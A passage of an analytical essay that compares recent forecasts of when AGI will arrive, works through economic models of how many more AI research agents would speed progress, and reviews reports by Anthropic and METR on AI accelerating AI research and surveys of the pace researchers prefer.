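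Many of the judgements that matter for AGI don't produce a score like this. Nobody can make 400 predictions about whether a superintelligence will stay safe, see how each turns out and give the best judges more votes. In Kaplan's network, people would also vote on values, and later events may never show who was right. Pooling should carry over better to parts of AI development that produce quick results, such as predicting which of several small training experiments will improve a model. A company could test that within months by comparing the crowd's predictions with those of its best researcher.

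## Forecasts and surveys of when AGI will arrive and how fast it should

Kaplan says a network could deliver superintelligence two to three years earlier than projected. How much that matters depends on the projection. Recent forecasts of AGI and similar milestones differ by more than 20 years, and one survey of AI researchers produced two dates 69 years apart.

### The latest forecasts

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. That is roughly the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI.

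Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts. Early in 2026, its users gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). By late July, their median forecast was October 2032.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports a median date of 2050 for AGI.

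In the autumn of 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Their forecasts are the oldest in the table, though a journal has since published the results.

| Forecast | Made in | What has to happen | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, superhuman AI researcher | November 2026 | A company prefers AI researchers alone to the best human ones alone | Probably 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
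| AI Futures Project, top-expert-dominating AI | November 2026 | AI is better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | The same |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | July 2026 | One system passes a Turing test, exam questions and a video game | August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 | None |
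| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | April–May 2026 | AI beats top-10% professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost | 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence | Autumn 2023 | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 | Science continues undisrupted |
| AI Impacts, full automation of labour | Autumn 2023 | For any occupation, somebody could build machines that do it better and more cheaply | 2116 | The same |

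The dates from Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute are medians, and those from AI Impacts are the years by which researchers on the whole saw a 50% chance.

The median panellist gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and the median date of 2050 assumes that it does. Someone who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at $0.8 \times 0.5 = 40\%$, so their unconditional median would be later.

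### Why the dates are decades apart

Some of the gap comes from differing definitions. The same website gives dates four years apart for its two versions of general AI, and the version with the later date requires a robot that can build a model car. The *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, which, as Lee points out, leaves nothing to check the prediction against. The report does grade its own predictions every year, and it rated two of its ten previous ones correct, five partly correct and three wrong.

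The two dates from AI Impacts are harder to explain this way. By its definitions, machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably also do every occupation, since occupations are made of tasks. Full automation should therefore become possible no later than high-level machine intelligence. Researchers predicted it would come 69 years later, which suggests their answers depend a good deal on how the question is asked.

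Definitions also can't explain why the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute disagree, so the two groups must have very different expectations of how fast AI will improve. Both are forecasting AI that can do office work very well, and the institute's standard is if anything easier to meet. Yet the AI Futures Project gives its own standard a 35% to 65% chance of being met before 2028.

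When AGI will arrive depends largely on whether AI will speed up the research that produces better AI. Researchers have long been split on this. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 54% of respondents said an argument for an intelligence explosion had about even odds or better of being broadly correct, compared with 51% in 2016.

Forecasts of faster AI progress have recently been more accurate, at least over short periods. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions about the last 18 months. Superforecasters had predicted much too little progress, AI experts somewhat too little, and company leaders slightly too much. But accurate predictions over 18 months are limited evidence about when AGI will arrive, which may depend on obstacles nobody has met yet.

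The AI Futures Project has been revising its forecasts quickly. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI that could replace a company's software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group judged that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in its scenario *AI 2027*. In November it estimated that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic by as much as the scenario had projected for five months later. Even under the most aggressive version of the group's model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

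These forecasts are sensitive to numbers that nobody has measured well. In August, the AI Futures Project described a simple way to date the automated coder. Let $u$ be how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo estimated that $u$ was 2, that $u-1$ was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a $u$ of 20. The wait is then

$$5 \times \log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 21 \text{ months},$$

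which gives the spring of 2028. If programmers were only 20% faster in August, it would take 33 months. If $u-1$ doubles every three and a half months, as the group infers from surveys of Anthropic's staff, it would take 15. So reasonable disagreement about how much AI helps programmers today can move the date by a year and a half.

### What a hundred times as many agents would add

Forecasters treat collective methods mainly as a larger research workforce. Many AI agents can work on improving AI at the same time, so forecasters have to estimate how much faster a thousand agents would make progress than ten.

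Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a standard economic model of innovation. Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model of the same ability. Let $L$ be the number of researchers. In the usual version of the model, efficiency improves at the rate

$$\dot{A} = L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}.$$

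The power $\lambda$ is normally below one, because researchers working in parallel overlap. Two of them may try the same idea in the same week, or one may spend a month on a problem that another's result would have made irrelevant. With 100 times as many agents, the rate of progress rises by a factor of

$$100^{0.5} = 10 \quad\text{or}\quad 100^{0.3} \approx 4,$$

depending on whether $\lambda$ is 0.5 or 0.3. At the lower value, even 10,000 times as many agents would make progress only about 16 times as fast. Both values are illustrations. The right one depends on the work, since agent teams do well on tasks that divide into separate parts and badly on tasks whose steps depend on one another.

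The gain also fades if $\beta$ is positive, meaning that good ideas get harder to find. If $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5, a hundredfold increase in agents initially makes algorithmic efficiency grow ten times as fast. By the time algorithms are 100 times as efficient, growth has slowed to its original rate.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that once AI contributes as much research as people do, the total work of AI researchers would keep growing at least 25-fold a year. This is because computing power for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and each unit of it supports ten times as many AI researchers as the year before. With only extra copies of one model, research would go five times as fast after a year if its speed scales with the number of researchers to the power of 0.5, and 2.6 times as fast if the power is 0.3. But the paper argues that developers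 could instead run fewer, smarter models, and that making a group of AI researchers smarter will often add far more than doubling its size. So even someone who wants a large network has a reason to keep training better single models.

### What else holds research back

Agents need computing power for experiments as well as for thinking. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing in 2024 on the final training of its models, and 90% on experiments and other training that never reached the public. If a company ran 100 times as many agents without buying more chips for experiments, each agent could run a hundredth as many experiments. Choosing better experiments would partly compensate. Two economists tried to estimate how far researchers can substitute for experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

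Agents may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and that agents make one of them 100 times as efficient. Training would then need 50.5% as much computing power as before, so overall efficiency would slightly less than double. Further improvements to the first process alone could never raise it beyond double the original level. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, in which progress accelerates until the part that agents haven't sped up limits it. Agents will probably help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and least with designing new architectures.

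Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare research agents to robots that help pick apples, because many observers think agents only get the low-hanging fruit. In this analogy, a hundred more robots with the same reach would clear the lower branches sooner but still couldn't reach the upper ones. To get the higher apples, a network would have to extend its members' reach, and this is the part of Kaplan's argument with the least evidence.

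Whether any speed-up feeds on itself is a further question. Cunningham and colleagues measure AI's ability with Epoch's Capabilities Index. They estimate that acceleration would sustain itself, without extra people or computing power, if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them imply about 9%. If the effect is proportional, each improvement now leads to further improvements about 0.6 times as large, which in turn lead to others. The total is

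$$1 + 0.6 + 0.6^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.6} = 2.5$$

times the original improvement. A network that made research more productive would therefore get a substantial bonus from feedback even though the process eventually ran down.

These figures are rough, and Cunningham and colleagues say the return has been increasing lately. Two of the economists wrote in a METR note that the calibration was "very loose" and that they couldn't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

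### AI's share of AI research

Anthropic has published more than most companies about how much research its AI does. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September, Anthropic reported 30,000 agents working simultaneously and published an index of the research work that Claude "leads" under human supervision. Claude's share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings.

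OpenAI's staff have increased their use of agents too. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August.

We can infer little from these measures of activity about how much sooner better models will arrive. We can't put the number of agents straight into the formula without knowing how many worked on research and how many there were before. The index is a little more informative. If the 26% of work that Claude leads used to take 26% of the staff's time and now takes none, the work as a whole would go $1/0.74 \approx 1.35$ times as fast. Any larger speed-up would have to come from AI helping with work that people still lead.

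Evidence about the pace of AI research has changed quickly. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic publicly reported in August that AI had sped up its research a great deal, though by less than double. In a private version of the report, it said it had plausibly already more than doubled its pace. In September, Anthropic still had not found a sustained doubling. Published estimates then rose from at least 1.5 times the old pace to 1.7 and 1.9 within about six weeks, partly because the later ones included unreleased models (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

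The estimate of 1.9 comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and is the basis for METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the estimate a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but considers that share very uncertain. AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers and doesn't yet replace them.

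METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up could help others go faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

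Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that its best internal model made them around 12 times as productive. If both this and the doubled pace were accurate, $\lambda$ would be about

$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 12} \approx 0.28.$$

If half of the progress came from computing power that kept growing as before, the value would be 0.44. These values are close to those in the worked example, but METR regards the polls as very weak evidence. People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a May 2026 METR survey, METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about earlier studies of this bias.

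A doubled pace also does not prove that AI has begun to accelerate its own development. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows mathematically that progress can be rapid without such self-amplification, and that self-amplification can begin before anyone sees an acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of an earlier acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to the arrival of reasoning models.

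### Whether a forecast supports Kaplan's saving

None of the forecasts in the table estimates how much sooner AGI would arrive if developers connected existing models instead of training larger ones. The AI Futures Project's model combines the labour of people and AI agents, but as workers who help build the next AI model. The AI Impacts milestones don't specify a method for reaching them. Metaculus may even exclude Kaplan's design, because its rules require one unified system, not a collection of specialised subsystems put together to pass the tests.

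The formula can still show what saving two and a half years would take. If AGI is $T$ years away, progress has to be $T/(T-2.5)$ times as fast as forecast. Metaculus's date is about six years away, so progress would have to be 1.7 times as fast. If research produced all of the progress, developers would need about three times as many agents as they would otherwise use if the power is 0.5, and six times as many if it is 0.3. If half of the progress comes from computing power that the extra agents don't affect, they would need about 6 and 19 times as many, respectively.

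An increase of that size is harder to achieve than it sounds next to Kaplan's millions of agents, because developers are already adding agents as fast as they can pay for them, and the forecast presumably includes some of that growth. The network would have to use several times more agents than they do, with enough chips to run them, or get much more out of the same number through better organisation.

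If AGI would otherwise arrive in 2050, progress would need to be only about 12% faster, provided the improvement lasted for more than 20 years. The saving is impossible on the AI Futures Project's forecast, under which AGI may be less than two and a half years away. The more strongly someone believes that agents are already transforming AI research, the fewer years they should expect a network to be able to save.

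A network's effect on when AGI arrives would also be hard to see in the forecasts, because they shift for other reasons. Kokotajlo moved his date for the automated coder by more than a year in a single update, though no one had switched to a collective method. Forecasters could test Kaplan's claim more directly by giving two dates for AGI, one if developers put most of their money into networks of existing models and one if they keep training larger models. The difference would still only be a forecast of the time saved.

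### The pace researchers want

In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts also asked researchers what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. It told them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally.

| Preferred rate | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
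| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

Slightly more researchers wanted faster progress than slower, and no option came close to a majority. About 15% of those invited took part. Most groups responded at similar rates, which is reassuring, but within a group, researchers worried about AI could have been more or less willing to answer than others, so a difference of a few points between "faster" and "slower" is too small to mean much.

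The question's wording removes the main practical objection to slowing down, since nobody loses a lead if every project slows equally. The answers are therefore a good indication of which pace researchers thought was best, but not of whether they would want their own laboratory to slow down alone. The question also doesn't mention AGI or say what any extra time would be used for.

The researchers answered in 2023, and "current speed" now means something different. Someone who was happy with the pace then might want a slowdown in 2026, if METR is right that Anthropic's pace has since doubled. Others may have become more relaxed after three years of useful products. Surveying the same researchers again would show how their views have changed.

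The July letter, signed by 1,200 employees, is more recent evidence, but the signers selected themselves, so their number doesn't show what share of their colleagues agreed. The letter also asked only for the ability to slow down. Company leaders disagree publicly. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a slower pace, while Jensen Huang opposed it.

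### Whether forecasts include delays for safety

The AI Futures Project now bases its forecasts on development going as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdowns. In August it explained that it had previously been unclear about this and that its forecasters had been making different assumptions. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, which the forecasts leave out.

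Metaculus asks when a system will actually exist and its developer will announce it, so its users should allow for treaties, training pauses and companies that keep their best models private. The median doesn't show how many months they added for any of these. The Forecasting Research Institute also asks about AGI actually arriving, so its panellists should allow for the same delays.

The AI Impacts questions are about when something becomes feasible, assuming that science continues without major disruption. The answer would be the same if a company could build such a machine but held it back for testing. A treaty that stopped the research might or might not count as a disruption, and respondents may have read the condition in different ways.

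Because of these differences, nobody can work out how long safety measures are expected to delay AGI by subtracting the AI Futures Project's date from Metaculus's. The two groups would probably disagree even if they made the same assumptions. If the United States and China agreed tomorrow to slow AI development for two years, Metaculus's median ought to move later, while the AI Futures Project could leave its forecast unchanged.
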